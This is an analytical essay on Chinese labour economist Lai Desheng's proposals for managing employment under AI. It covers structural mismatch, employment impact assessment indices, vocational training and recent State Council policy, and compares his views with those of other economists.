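# Lai Desheng's policy proposals for employment in the age of artificial intelligence

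## Who is Lai Desheng, and what employment problem does he want to solve?

Lai Desheng (赖德胜) is a Chinese labour economist at the Central Party School in Beijing, the Communist Party's leading college for senior officials. Since the 1990s he has written about graduate unemployment, divided labour markets and the quality of jobs. More recently he has studied how the Chinese government can make employment a priority of economic policy in practice. He has written little about artificial intelligence itself, but his proposals are relevant to it because they cover what a government can do in any wave of technical change: estimate in advance how a policy will affect jobs, change what schools and employers teach, and make it easier to change jobs.

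In October 2026, the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on adapting to AI and building an employment-friendly pattern of development (the October 2026 Opinions). The document sets out 18 main tasks in six areas, according to Guo (2026) in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai.

### From Beijing Normal University to the Central Party School

Lai comes from Anyuan in Jiangxi province. He earned his first two degrees in economics at Beijing Normal University, which hired him as a teaching assistant in 1991. In 1997 he finished a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research academy in the field. He became a professor in 1999. According to the CV on Beijing Normal University's *LAI Desheng* page, whose last entries date from 2015, he ran the university's press from 2003 to 2007, directed its Center for Labor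 Market Research from 2003 and was dean of its Business School from 2008. A shorter biography from the university says the Ministry of Education named him a Changjiang Scholar, a national honor for academics, in 2012.

His research interests have been fairly consistent. He published on the institutional segmentation of the labour market in 1996, on segmentation and graduate unemployment in 2001, and on "educated unemployment", with Tian Yongpo, in 2005. From 2011 he and several co-authors published a regular report on the Chinese labour market. The volume *2018中国劳动力市场发展报告* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2018) deals with balance in the labour market as the economy moves from fast growth to what officials call "high-quality development".

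By 2023 he had moved to the Central Party School (National Academy of Governance). *从战略高度统筹促进青年就业* (2023), an article on youth employment, lists him in the school's department of social and ecological civilisation. So does *健全就业影响评估机制的逻辑与路径* (Lai, Wang and Peng, 2026), a paper on assessing how policies affect employment.

The School's part in policymaking is mostly indirect. In *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, a speech to a national conference on Party schools, Xi called the schools the main channel for training the Party's leading officials and insisted that they belong to the Party before anything else. The School also publishes *Study Times*, a newspaper in which prominent economists present proposals to officials. Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026) summarises one such front-page article. The School's academic affairs office also runs a column with the journal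 *Chinese Cadres Tribune* in which scholars answer questions that officials bring to their courses. In June 2024 Zheng Gongcheng, not Lai, answered a question about how to improve both the quality and the number of jobs. Lai's post at the School therefore puts him close to the people who carry out policy, but it isn't evidence that he drafts it.

His documented advisory work is typical of a senior academic. He has sat on the Ministry of Education's steering committee for economics teaching and on review committees for China's two national research funds, and he has been a vice president of the Beijing Human Resources and Social Security Society. In 2009 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, commissioned him to study how to expand employment as it prepared the 12th Five-Year Plan. He later did commissioned research on innovation, entrepreneurship and jobs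 for the Ministry of Science and Technology, on the payment of migrant workers' wages for the World Bank, and on rest periods for the International Labour Organization. A search found no record that he has held a seat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body whose members submit policy proposals, or made a proposal there. Mo Rong, head of a labour research academy, was the expert who briefed the Politburo at its study session on employment in May 2024, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第十四次集体学习时强调*.

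### The official terms he works with

Lai writes inside a set of official concepts, and his proposals are hard to follow without them.

**Employment-first policy** is the government's commitment to treat employment as a priority goal of economic policy, alongside growth and prices. It grew out of narrower labour market policies, which act on workers. In the late 1990s, China had young people looking for first jobs, migrants arriving from the countryside and state enterprises laying off workers, all at the same time. *坚持就业优先 促进高质量充分就业* (Mo and Yin, 2024) traces the response from a 1998 programme of basic support and re-employment centres for laid-off workers to a first round of "active employment policy" in 2002. *正确认识和着力促进高质量充分就业* (Zheng, 2024) describes the later step of bringing employment into macroeconomic policy, so that ministries that do not deal with labour would also have to consider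 jobs.

This policy now aims for **high-quality full employment**. The Party adopted the phrase at its 2022 congress, and in May 2024 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, declared it the new mission of employment work. In *促进高质量充分就业*, Xi (2024) defines it for the economy as a whole as enough job openings, fair access, a better structure of employment, efficient matching of workers to jobs, and harmonious labour relations. For the individual worker, it means a stable job with reasonable pay, dependable social insurance and safe conditions. In the same speech, Xi asked for stronger assessment of how major policies and projects affect employment, the subject of Lai's 2026 paper.

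**Structural mismatch** means that jobs stay vacant while people look for work, because skills, places or expectations do not fit. Xi called it the main problem in Chinese employment.

A technology has two opposite effects on employment, **displacement** and **job creation**. Guo summarises a recent paper by Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo that explains how each works. Firms have a reason to replace a person when AI does the task more cheaply. AI can also create jobs, because more productive firms may need more staff, lower costs reduce prices and so raise demand, and new occupations appear. On Zhang and Yang's reading, most researchers are optimistic about the long run and pessimistic about the short run. Cai Fang, probably the best-known Chinese labour economist writing on AI, is more guarded in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), warning that the new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and may come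 later.

### Why graduates and employers miss each other

Lai diagnoses the problem most fully in the youth employment article. He writes that young people face some pressure from their numbers, but that the bigger problem is structural, with graduates complaining that they struggle to find work and employers that they struggle to find staff. He traces this to several causes.

The first lies in what young people have learned. Lai borrows the American economist Gary Becker's distinction between general human capital, such as language and arithmetic, which is useful in any job, and specific human capital, such as the ability to fly an aircraft, which is useful only in some. New entrants to the workforce have mostly the general kind, but firms want the specific kind quickly. Many graduates have also specialised in fields with weak demand. New entrants average 14 years of schooling, so most have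 been through higher education, yet fewer than half of graduates studied science, engineering, agriculture or medicine. Lai thinks an economy that is upgrading its manufacturing needs more graduates in these subjects, and he notes that engineering graduates have consistently been among the quickest to find work.

Unlike Lai, Du Yang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, judges the fit between China's skilled workforce and its industries to be reasonable overall. Writing in *People's Daily* (2026), Du puts the share of Chinese graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at about 40 per cent, higher than in the United States, Germany or Britain. This is compatible with Lai's figure, which also counts graduates in agriculture and medicine. They disagree because Du compares China with other countries, while Lai compares the supply of graduates with what Chinese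 employers are asking for. Lai's comparison is more useful for explaining why a particular graduate has no job.

Lai also blames the division of the labour market into a primary market, with good pay and conditions, and a secondary market, with worse ones. If people could move easily from the secondary market to the primary one, a graduate would do well to take a modest job and look for a better one later. He argues that institutional barriers in China make that move difficult, so graduates compete for primary jobs and leave secondary ones unfilled.

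This is the strongest part of the diagnosis, because it explains why vacancies go unfilled without assuming that anyone is acting foolishly. But it fits poorly with another of his explanations. Lai attributes some youth joblessness to the attitudes of young people who "lie flat" (opt out of striving), prefer casual work paid by the day, or have too high a reservation wage (the lowest pay they would accept). He concedes that the causes are complicated, and he offers no data on how much attitudes contribute. If a poor first job does trap people, holding out for a better one is a sensible response to the barriers, and telling young people that all work has dignity will do little to change their behaviour.

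The last obstacle Lai lists is poor information about vacancies. Recruitment sites carry so many advertisements that applicants cannot tell which are worth answering, and some employers never advertise publicly.

Unfilled vacancies alongside unemployed graduates prove that mismatch exists, but they do not alone establish that the problem is "more structural" than one of numbers. Showing that mismatch outweighs a plain shortage of jobs would take a count of vacancies against job seekers, and Lai gives none. Later evidence indicates that the mismatch is at least growing. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that, across the market, Chinese workers' education and occupations have become less well matched to the jobs they hold.

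Besides mismatch, Lai devotes a large part of the article to creating jobs. He says employment ultimately depends on growth, but some kinds of growth produce more jobs than others. He looks first to private firms, which by his figures provide more than 80 per cent of urban employment and more than 90 per cent of new urban jobs. He looks next to services, which already account for nearly half of all employment and add more jobs than other sectors for the same amount of growth. Lai thinks this is one reason employment held up while the economy was under strain.

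His example is care for the elderly. The country was ageing fast but had fewer than 2 million care workers, of whom fewer than 20,000 held a certificate. He does not discuss whether graduates would want these jobs, but his own account of the divided market implies that many would refuse them unless pay and prospects improved. Creating such jobs therefore also depends on removing the barriers.

### Machines, platforms and the "balance point"

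A search of Lai's work found only one passage on AI and jobs, a short one in the same 2023 article. He writes that the replacement of workers by machines is unavoidable as AI, big data and the internet of things spread, but that manufacturing will remain an important employer of young people for a considerable time. He argues that policy should find a "balance point" between technological innovation and stable employment.

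Lai accepts displacement as a fact and does not propose to stop it. He looks to the digital economy for new jobs. He cites official figures showing that value added in what Chinese statisticians call the "three new" economy (new industries, new forms of business and new business models) passed 21 trillion yuan in 2022, more than 17 per cent of GDP, and grew faster than the economy as a whole. Many young people have found work there, and some have used online platforms to start businesses and employ others. He also recognises that much of this work is badly protected, which he calls one of the sector's growing pains, and he wants the law updated to address it. Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of labour whom Guo quotes, counts 85 million people in delivery, ride-hailing, domestic and similar services in 2025.

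Lai was equally positive about technology in May 2024, in *发展新质生产力，需要怎样的新型劳动者？*, a newspaper roundtable on "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth led by innovation. He defined these forces by advanced technology, its efficient conversion into production, and high-quality development, and he named the digital economy among the industries that will decide national competitiveness. His definition does not mention which jobs such industries might eliminate.

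One gap in these statements is that the 2023 passage is about factories. Generative AI, which writes text and code, also affects office work, where many of the humanities and social science graduates in his own diagnosis hope to be employed. Its effect on mismatch there is not obvious. Zhang and Li found that the fit between education and job had been improving in the occupations most exposed to AI, against the trend in the wider market. This could mean that AI helps people find suitable work, or that employers are hiring fewer people and choosing more carefully, which would be much worse for graduates.

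The other gap is that Lai does not estimate how many jobs machines will replace, or how soon. A balance point is of little use to a government that cannot tell which side of it the economy is on. Wang Yi set out a more specific programme for AI in *People's Daily* on 20 July 2026, calling for assessments of the employment risks of AI applications and limits on the algorithms that manage platform workers. Lai's contribution to the measurement problem is the 2026 paper on employment impact assessment, which covers public policy in general.

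## How would he make job effects count in economic and technology policy?

In an employment impact assessment, officials estimate how a policy, project or technology will affect jobs before it goes ahead, then check the actual effects afterwards. In their 2026 paper on the subject, Lai and colleagues regard assessment as an important tool for reaching the Party's goal of high-quality full employment. Officials choosing between two projects usually have figures for investment and output. If they have no comparable figure for jobs, they can easily leave employment out of the decision, even if the government often declares it a priority.

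### The 2026 paper

Lai and colleagues mainly fault present practice for a "path dependency" on putting GDP first, in which officials who have long ranked policies by growth continue to do so. Regions also differ widely in how they carry out assessments, and the assessments lack supporting systems, trained professionals and mature experience.

Their main remedy is a composite index with a macro part and a micro part, divided into nine headings and then into 30 indicators. The paper's abstract gives employment opportunities, environment and structure as examples of the headings. Its example indicators are the surveyed urban unemployment rate, the number of people in work and the labour force participation rate (the share of working-age people who have or want a job). The index is probably a way to measure high-quality full employment as Xi defined it in 2024. His definition also has nine elements,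 five for the economy and four for the individual worker, and the headings in the abstract match the start of his list.

Such an index describes the state of employment in a place. To measure the impact of a policy, assessors need two values of it:

effect of the policy = index with the policy − index without it

Nobody can observe both, so assessors must estimate one of them from similar places or past trends. The abstract does not explain how they should do this. It also gives no weights for the 30 indicators, although the result can depend on them when a project destroys jobs but raises average pay.

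Lai and colleagues would put the index to use by building on the laws and regulations of the employment-first strategy. They would start in counties, work out the details through pilot programmes, and involve departments outside the labour administration. This establishes who would assess policies and with which data, but the abstract leaves open when in the decision process the assessment would happen, how large a policy must be to need one, and whether a bad result could stop or change anything. Starting in counties limits the harm from mistakes. But counties are also likely to have the fewest trained assessors, and ministries, provinces and firms make many of the decisions that matter most for technology.

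Lai and Wang Yan (2024) measured job effects after the fact in *“双碳”目标下绿色发展的就业效应*. They compared 30 Chinese provinces from 2007 to 2021 and found that greener development raised employment, especially in the east and where services dominate. An assessor who applied the national average to a western county would therefore overestimate the jobs gained. The study also used 15 years of data, which would not exist for a new technology.

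### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a city considers subsidising an automated warehouse that would replace 300 sorters and hire 40 technicians.

| What the assessors count | What they find |
|---|---|
| Net jobs | 300 posts go and 40 come, a direct loss of 260 |
| Timing | The sorters leave in spring; the technicians start in autumn |
| Place | The new site is 40 kilometres from where most sorters live |
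| Skills | 15 sorters could qualify as technicians after six months of training |
| Pay | A sorter earns 6,000 yuan a month, a technician 10,000 |

Total wages fall from 1.8 million yuan a month to 400,000, even though average pay rises by two thirds. In a city with a million people in the labour force, 260 more unemployed would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the unemployment rate, too little to show in a figure rounded to one decimal place. A broad index like Lai's is therefore better for assessing a large policy than a single warehouse, for which assessors would need the employer's staffing plan.

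The city must also ask whether the firm would automate without the subsidy. If it would, the subsidy causes no job losses but also achieves nothing, so the city should keep the money. If it would not, the city is paying to remove 260 jobs. It could refuse, spend the money on machines that take over only the heaviest lifting, or attach conditions. It might, for example, require the firm to spread the change over two years and stop hiring. If 30 per cent of sorters normally leave each year, 147 would remain at the end, so about half the posts would disappear without dismissals. The firm could then retrain some of the remaining sorters and help the rest find work before it receives the final payment. The assessment should still count all 260 lost jobs, because they would no longer be available to future job seekers.

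Robots now do 90 per cent of the formerly manual work at a Beijing sorting centre of the online retailer JD, according to reports cited by Yuan (2026) in *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*. Zhang Ying (2026), in the legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查*, writes that JD plans to retrain 700,000 manual workers for other posts but expects robot maintenance to absorb only about 10,000.

### What the government adopted, and when

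Xi's May 2024 speech made employment impact assessment an official principle well before Lai's paper. The State Council applied it to AI in August 2025, when its "AI+" plan for spreading the technology through the economy called for stronger assessment of the employment risks of AI applications, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

In October 2025 the Fourth Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for better assessment, monitoring and early warning of effects on employment, and for a comprehensive response to the effects of new technology and changes abroad. Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning agency, reported this in a *Study Times* article that Geopolitechs translated. Gong also wanted indicators that track effects by region, industry and occupation, so that damage hidden in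 a citywide total would be visible.

On 27 January 2026, the labour ministry announced that it would issue a document on AI and jobs, with targeted support for key industries and more help for graduates and other young people, according to *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). Lai and colleagues published their paper in the first journal issue of that year.

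The State Council followed on 11 June with its employment-first plan for 2026–2030. The plan follows Xi in treating mismatch as the main problem, and it requires policy, at a minimum, to avoid mass unemployment. Zhang Ying notes that it also calls for a sound mechanism for assessing how major policies and projects affect employment. Some local governments were already trying the idea. In June, the news site The Paper reported in *政协委员关注人工智能对就业影响* (2026) that the labour bureau of Changzhou, in Jiangsu province, was exploring an assessment system after a local political adviser raised AI's effect on vulnerable groups.

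The Opinions the government published on 23 October 2026 go furthest on AI. Xinhua's summary lists the six areas as job creation, an employment-friendly path for AI upgrading, workers' skills, employment services, labour rights and social insurance, and risk monitoring. Two provisions in the text of the Opinions bear directly on decisions about technology.

Under item 6, AI should be introduced first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Officials should be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. The State Council also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.

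Item 7 sets up an employment risk assessment for AI applications. If a project in market access could cause a large employment shock, officials must assess that risk while they review the project, and the relevant departments must arrange support for job changes. In other fields, officials assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them wide discretion. The invented warehouse would probably fall under this looser rule.

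Zhang Ying points out that the State Council did not define a large shock, prescribe a method or set a penalty, and that its wording creates no legal duty for firms. She still thinks the assessment carries more institutional weight than any other provision, because it is part of an existing review and later rules could make it a real hurdle. According to Zhu (2026) in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响*, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission promised stronger monitoring and early warning of job replacement on 3 November, but did not supply the missing definitions.

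This order of events limits what anyone can credit to Lai. He and his colleagues expanded on a principle that Xi and the Fourth Plenum had already set out. Their index and county pilots came before the June plan and the October Opinions, but item 7 includes neither the index nor the pilots. Where the texts agree, it is most likely because scholars and drafters were working from the same Party documents.

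### Who pays, and which machines get built

In March 2026, Ma Yide, a law professor and deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, proposed employment impact assessments for AI, modelled on environmental impact assessments. Under his proposal, reported in *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*, firms that replace people with AI on a large scale would assess the effects beforehand and monitor them during the change. If a project destroyed more jobs than it created, the firm would have to fund retraining and re-employment. Ma argued that policy had concentrated on new occupations and neglected preventing job losses. Displaced workers used to find jobs in services, but automated customer service and shopping guides now threaten those jobs too.

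In the warehouse example, Ma's rule would charge the firm for the loss of 260 jobs whether or not it took a subsidy. The rule therefore covers private decisions, which an assessment of public policy misses. But it also gives the firm a reason to understate the loss, for instance by counting optimistic forecasts of new jobs elsewhere. Lai's joint assessment by several departments would be less vulnerable to such understatement, though an official who wants the investment has a similar motive.

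Cai Fang would intervene earlier, before anyone has chosen the machine. Labour productivity is output divided by labour, and Cai observes in the 2025 article on steering AI that a firm can raise it by increasing output as well as by cutting labour. A firm whose 300 sorters handle 300,000 parcels a day can raise output per worker by 50% if it handles the same number of parcels with 200 sorters, or if it keeps all 300 and handles 450,000 parcels. The second option works only if customers send that many parcels. Cai therefore makes job creation depend on AI raising productivity, higher productivity raising incomes, and higher incomes creating new demand.

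Cai distrusts the market here because firms may go on replacing workers after the labour shortage ends, when people are looking for work. In standard theory, firms invent ways to save whatever is scarce, and labour in China has been getting scarcer. By Cai's figures, the country installed 51 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2023. Cai wants government to side openly with workers, as the weaker party, and to write this into law. People would keep the final say over hiring and mass dismissals, and officials would continuously assess effects on employment.

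Cai also suggests weakening employers' motive to replace workers. If the state provides more of what households need, Cai reasons, employers will face lower wage costs and machines will save them less. The evidence is a comparison of 118 countries and regions, in which government spending takes a larger share of the economy as income rises. This does not show that public services make labour cheaper for firms. Someone has to pay for the services, and if a tax on wages paid for them, labour costs would go back up.

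Cai has the broadest aim of the three and the least specific procedure. Ma is clearest about who pays. Only Lai and colleagues give a full list of things to measure, and their index would be of some use to the other two.

### Can it work?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. The economist Peng Wensheng (2026), in *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧*, recalls a forum where another speaker expected AI to add 10 to 20 percentage points to growth, ten times the figure Peng had cited. Peng concludes that a framework for analysis is more useful than any particular number. Zhang Junbin (2026), in *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期*, cites two well-known figures, neither of which helps a city decide what to do about its sorters. In an OECD survey of 8,000 firms in 14 countries, only 1 to 2 per cent of those using AI were cutting staff because of it. The World Economic Forum expects 92 million jobs to disappear worldwide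 by 2030 and 170 million to appear.

Some of the forecasts an assessor needs are harder than others. The employer knows roughly how many people the new warehouse will need, but nobody knows how many jobs cheaper parcel delivery will create elsewhere. A useful assessment would report the two figures separately, so that a guess about jobs elsewhere could not cancel out a fairly firm figure for the warehouse. Much also depends on whether firms use the technology they buy, and Li and Wang Anqi (2026), in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, call for better measurement of this. Shen (2026), in *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能*, would have firms assess before they introduce AI, adjust their training plans during the change, and track afterwards how workers fared. This would not improve the initial forecast, but it would limit the harm from a bad one. Cai adds that waiting for certainty would waste the present "short quiet period",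 when hiring of junior programmers is already falling but the national totals still look stable.

Assessing job effects may also slow useful technology, and concern for jobs already seems to be doing so. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions*, reports that taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's driverless taxis in 2024, and that the authorities then froze new approvals for several months. An industry representative told Scanlon that the delivery platform Meituan had held back its driverless vehicles under government pressure to protect couriers.

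Yuan replies that the October 2026 Opinions are meant to let workers respond earlier, not to slow technology. A Renmin University professor makes the stronger argument in *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026) that uncontrolled job losses would provoke enough resistance to obstruct AI. The Wuhan case partly supports this, since the freeze followed a public outcry, and an earlier assessment might have led to a gradual rollout instead. Still, when the State Council asks for care over the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, it is asking for some delay. To judge whether the delay is worthwhile, an assessment would have to record both the effects on jobs and what the city gives up, such as cheaper deliveries or fewer injuries.

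The hardest objection to answer is that local officials will treat weighing job effects as a formality. Wang Haijun and colleagues (2024) offer indirect evidence in *“稳就业”是否驱动了“稳投资”？*, which draws on job targets from 3,934 annual reports by city governments. The targets raised business investment, partly through subsidies and credit, so officials were not ignoring them. But state-owned firms rushed their investment at the end of the year, and the effect was stronger in capital-intensive industries, which tend to create few jobs for the money invested. Officials appear to have cared more about meeting the targets than about the purpose behind them.

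Lai and colleagues propose a legal basis, pilots and the involvement of more departments. These would help, but a form with 30 indicators could easily become a formality in a county office where nobody is trained to fill it in. A pilot could test cheaply whether this happens if the county published its forecast before approving a project and a different department counted the jobs two years later.

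## What would he change in education and skills training?

Lai wants schools, employers and training companies to teach more of the skills that particular jobs require, with government support. He proposed this in the October 2023 article on youth employment as his first remedy for structural mismatch. None of the article's training proposals mentions AI, so their value today depends on whether their reasoning still holds when the technology changes every few months.

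### The argument from Becker

Lai argues that job-oriented vocational training is the only sure way to close the gap between the general human capital of new entrants and the specific skills that employers want. He gives no data on how quickly such training works, or on how it compares with employers hiring beginners and waiting for them to develop those skills.

Becker distinguished general from specific skills a little differently from Lai. For Becker, training is general if it makes a worker more productive at many firms, and specific if it does so only at the firm that provides it. Lai gives flying an aircraft as an example of a specific skill, but every airline values that ability, so by Becker's definition a pilot's training is largely general. The difference affects who will pay for training.

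A delivery company could send a 23-year-old clerk on a course in data analysis. The course costs 10,000 yuan and would raise the value of the clerk's work by 1,000 yuan a month for two years, or 24,000 yuan in all.

Suppose first that the course teaches software that only this company uses. No rival will pay extra for the skill, so the company can raise the clerk's wage by 300 yuan a month and keep the other 700. Over two years it keeps 16,800 yuan, which is 6,800 more than the course cost.

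Now suppose the course teaches methods any company can use. A rival that paid nothing for the course can offer the clerk almost 1,000 yuan more a month. The company must match the offer or lose the clerk, and either way it doesn't get its 10,000 yuan back. So it doesn't pay for the course, even though the course would produce 14,000 yuan more than it costs.

Becker's solution is for the clerk to pay, directly or by accepting a lower wage while learning, because the clerk benefits. But someone just out of university may have no savings, and banks rarely lend against a skill. A public grant or loan can then make worthwhile training possible. The public money is wasted if the company would have paid anyway, as some do because not every trained worker leaves.

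Lai doesn't make this argument, but it is the best economic case for the public support he asks for. It applies to most of the job skills he has in mind, because they are tied to an occupation rather than to one employer. There is some sign of the problem in China. Bao Chunlei of the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, in *中国における農民工の技能向上の経験と課題* (2022), lists weak motivation among both firms and workers as one reason why migrant workers have fewer skills than industry needs. That fits the case of the clerk, though firms may also hold back from training workers because the training is poor or they can hire skilled people elsewhere.

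### Three places to train

Lai wants schools and universities to work with industry, employers and research institutes to give students more courses and internships in which they can learn a job. He thinks firms should make it easier for young people to acquire skills and switch between them, for example through apprenticeships and work placements. He looks to outside training providers to train people who are changing occupation.

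He says the government should adopt "corresponding" support policies for each of the three kinds of training, to give providers more reason to improve its quality. He doesn't say whether this means grants, tax relief or something else, and he gives no amount.

The three places would probably need different kinds of help. A school needs firms to lend it equipment and experienced staff. A firm needs compensation for apprentices who leave once they are trained, and the government needs some assurance that a placement teaches a skill and isn't just cheap labour. Someone changing occupations may have no employer to share the fee.

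Paying for quality is also difficult. If the government pays an outside provider for each person enrolled, the provider gains by filling seats. Paying only for trainees who find work encourages the provider to pick people who would have found work anyway. Lai's wish to reward quality is sensible, but to measure it the government would need to compare trainees with similar people who did not take the course.

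### Universities, vocational colleges and later learning

Lai wants universities to plan their subjects around new technology and industry, and to train more people in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. He does not dismiss the humanities and social sciences, which he compares to one of a bird's two wings. He cites the needs of manufacturing and the growth of the digital economy as reasons for shifting the balance. This is the only place where he connects education with digital technology, and he does not propose that every student learn digital skills.

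He would also have universities take graduate employment as seriously as admissions and teaching, and have education authorities give employment figures more weight when they approve degree programmes and evaluate departments. This would penalise universities that keep enrolling students in subjects nobody hires from, but it would also give universities a reason to count doubtful jobs as real ones or to close a good programme after one bad year.

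He says little about vocational education beyond the training proposals. He wants the skills of vocational graduates, like those of university graduates, to match their jobs better, and he wants schools at every level to teach respect for work. The article does not mention lifelong learning. The closest it comes is outside training for people changing occupation, which would not help a 45-year-old whose existing job is slowly turning into a different one. Official policy has gone further on lifelong learning. In September 2026, according to Guo's *当就业遇上AI，劳动力市场迎来哪些改变？*, labour ministers from the Asia-Pacific economies in APEC backed a system of lifelong vocational training and better forecasts of the skills that employers will want.

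Lai's proposal to move students towards technical subjects has aged worst. He bases it on the high employment rates of engineering graduates, but these don't show that a student who switched from history to engineering would do equally well, and a large rise in the number of engineers would erode their advantage. AI also casts doubt on the proposal. *AI变革背景下的中国教育现代化* (2026), a research note from ShanghaiTech University, argues that subjects with high entrance scores are the easiest for AI to replace because they follow rules, and that people whose work needs emotional or manual skill are better placed. Yuan cites a Tsinghua University report that puts the "replacement rate" at 92 per cent for legal document assistants, 87 per cent for junior programmers and 85 per cent for basic market analysts. Yuan doesn't explain how Tsinghua calculated these rates, and they cannot be read as the share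 of people who will lose their jobs. But many graduates start in these standardised office jobs, and programming is the sort of technical work that Lai's change of subjects would prepare them for.

Degrees also take years to complete. A student who enters a four-year programme in 2027 graduates in 2031, so a university that plans around today's vacancies is guessing at those of 2031. Guo reports that Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo want a system for forecasting skill needs so that education can adjust in advance. That would help with slow changes such as ageing, but much less with AI, because a forecast made four years ago would have missed most of the AI that employers now use.

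Yang Po of Peking University had earlier argued for general skills over the specific skills Lai emphasizes. In *高职毕业生是否属于就业弱势群体？*, Yang found that people who graduated from vocational colleges in 2008 did worse at first than those who graduated with bachelor's degrees that year. Because technology in their occupations changed quickly, Yang concluded that vocational colleges should strengthen general skills that help graduates adapt. Lai is probably right that specific skills get a person hired sooner, but Yang was concerned with what happens some years later, and AI makes that concern more pressing.

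### What the evidence can show

China had 220 million skilled workers in 2025, of whom 74 million, or about a third, were highly skilled, according to figures from the former vice-minister Yang Zhiming that Guo reported in October 2026. Yang puts the share at 50 per cent in Germany and Japan. To match that with the same total, China would need another 36 million highly skilled workers. Growth in the skilled workforce has also slowed. In 2010, the peak year, 12.45 million people joined it, but by 2025 growth was down to 0.4 per cent. These numbers support Lai's call for more training, but they count qualifications of all kinds and don't measure whether a welder or a nurse can work with AI.

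The best Chinese evidence on digital skills and young people's jobs comes from *数字素养促进了青年高质量充分就业吗？* (Wang Haijun and Ge Chen, 2024). Wang and Ge used 10,690 observations from 2014 to 2020 from the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey. They included people who were between 16 and 35 in 2014 but excluded students. They scored digital literacy using questions about how often people used the internet for study, work, shopping and social life, and how important they thought it was.

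For 2014–2018, they followed the same people over time. A one-point rise in the score, which is more than a third of the full range, was associated with a 7.6 percentage point higher chance of having a job and about 8 per cent more pay. The employment gain was 13.9 percentage points for women and 1.4 for men. In the 2020 data, which used different questions, the overall employment gain was only 3.1 percentage points.

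It is hard to tell from this how much digital skill causes employment. The score includes using the internet for work, so a person who finds an office job will usually score higher afterwards even if the skill didn't help them get it. Wang and Ge tried to address such problems by using the average score of other people in the same city, and still found a gain of 6.8 points, though with less statistical certainty. But cities with many internet users also tend to have more jobs. Wang and Ge also conclude that the self-employed benefit more than employees, but their estimates for second jobs, satisfaction and flexible hours are statistically significant only for employees. The self-employed sample was small, so it is unclear how much digital skill helps the self-employed, who are the least likely to get training from an employer.

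The study applies to AI by analogy at best. It measures internet use, not training, and its data end before generative AI reached the public.

A search found no recent study for China that tests retraining directly by comparing workers who took a course with similar workers who did not. The closest evidence is in *人工智能时代的中国人力资本研究*, a 2026 review by Yi Junjian and Zhou Zikun of Peking University, which describes research by Braxton and Taska on workers who left their jobs because of technical change. These workers found it hard to learn the skills their old occupation now demanded, and moved to worse-paid jobs that used the skills they already had. This shows how valuable good retraining could be, but also that people do not easily retrain by themselves.

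### Who pays for learning AI?

The usual advice to workers is to learn AI, and many agree. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and Fudan University surveyed 6,691 people in two rounds, and 74.2 per cent thought that learning to use AI would make them more competitive at work. More respondents feared losing out to people who were better at using AI (62.0 per cent) than were uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job (54.3 per cent).

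Zhuang Jiachi, a sociologist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, discusses these results in *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* (2026). The most proficient users scored 71.3 on an index of personal anxiety, against 60.5 for beginners, even though they were far more confident that they could adapt (84.8 against 64.5). Zhuang's explanation is that experienced users see more clearly which of their skills are losing value. Another possibility is that anxious people put more effort into learning AI. The survey cannot rule this out because it records how people feel, not what training did for them.

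Zhuang objects that "everyone should learn AI" makes individuals responsible for a burden that society should share. Using AI well takes tools, time, data, an employer's permission and room to make mistakes. Permanent employees may get these at work, while a courier has to study between deliveries and family duties. People with better tools then get more practice and better jobs, and those left behind seem to be at fault. Zhuang wants training to be a basic right. Government would teach the basics, firms would train people for their own processes, and platforms would support the workers who depend on them. Rules would specify who pays and whether training counts as working time. Bettina Schaller, president of the World Employment Confederation, similarly said at a WorldSkills seminar that Guo covered that employees have no time to teach themselves, so employers must create it.

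Lai's proposals answer part of this. He makes institutions responsible for training and wants the state to support them, which is better than telling a graduate to buy an online course. The October 2026 Opinions take a similar approach with an AI training programme for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. But Lai's support goes to those who teach, while the learner's largest cost is often the wages lost during training. A sorter from the invented warehouse who earned 6,000 yuan a month would give up 36,000 yuan during six months of full-time training, even if the course were free. The technician's job would pay 4,000 yuan more a month, so recovering the loss would take nine months, and many families could not wait that long. Lai's article does not cover wages during training or paid study time. His call for schools to improve young people's attitude to work also shifts responsibility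 towards the individual, which Zhuang criticises.

### If AI learns the new task too

Even with public funding, a skill may lose its value before it has earned back the cost of the training. The clerk's 10,000-yuan course takes ten months to pay for itself. If AI takes over the analysis after eight months, 2,000 yuan of the cost is never recovered, and a grant only shifts that loss from the clerk to the taxpayer.

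Some training is still worthwhile. The framework that Yi and Zhou review treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines take over while others become more valuable or appear for the first time. If AI analyses the delivery data, someone may still have to notice that a depot reported the same parcels twice, and that requires understanding deliveries, not only knowing which buttons to press. Yi and Zhou also cite Chinese research which found that industrial robots increased demand for skills that transfer between occupations. The sensible version of Lai's plan for AI would therefore combine short courses for known vacancies with a broad education that makes later courses easier. His training proposals cover the short courses much better than the broad education.

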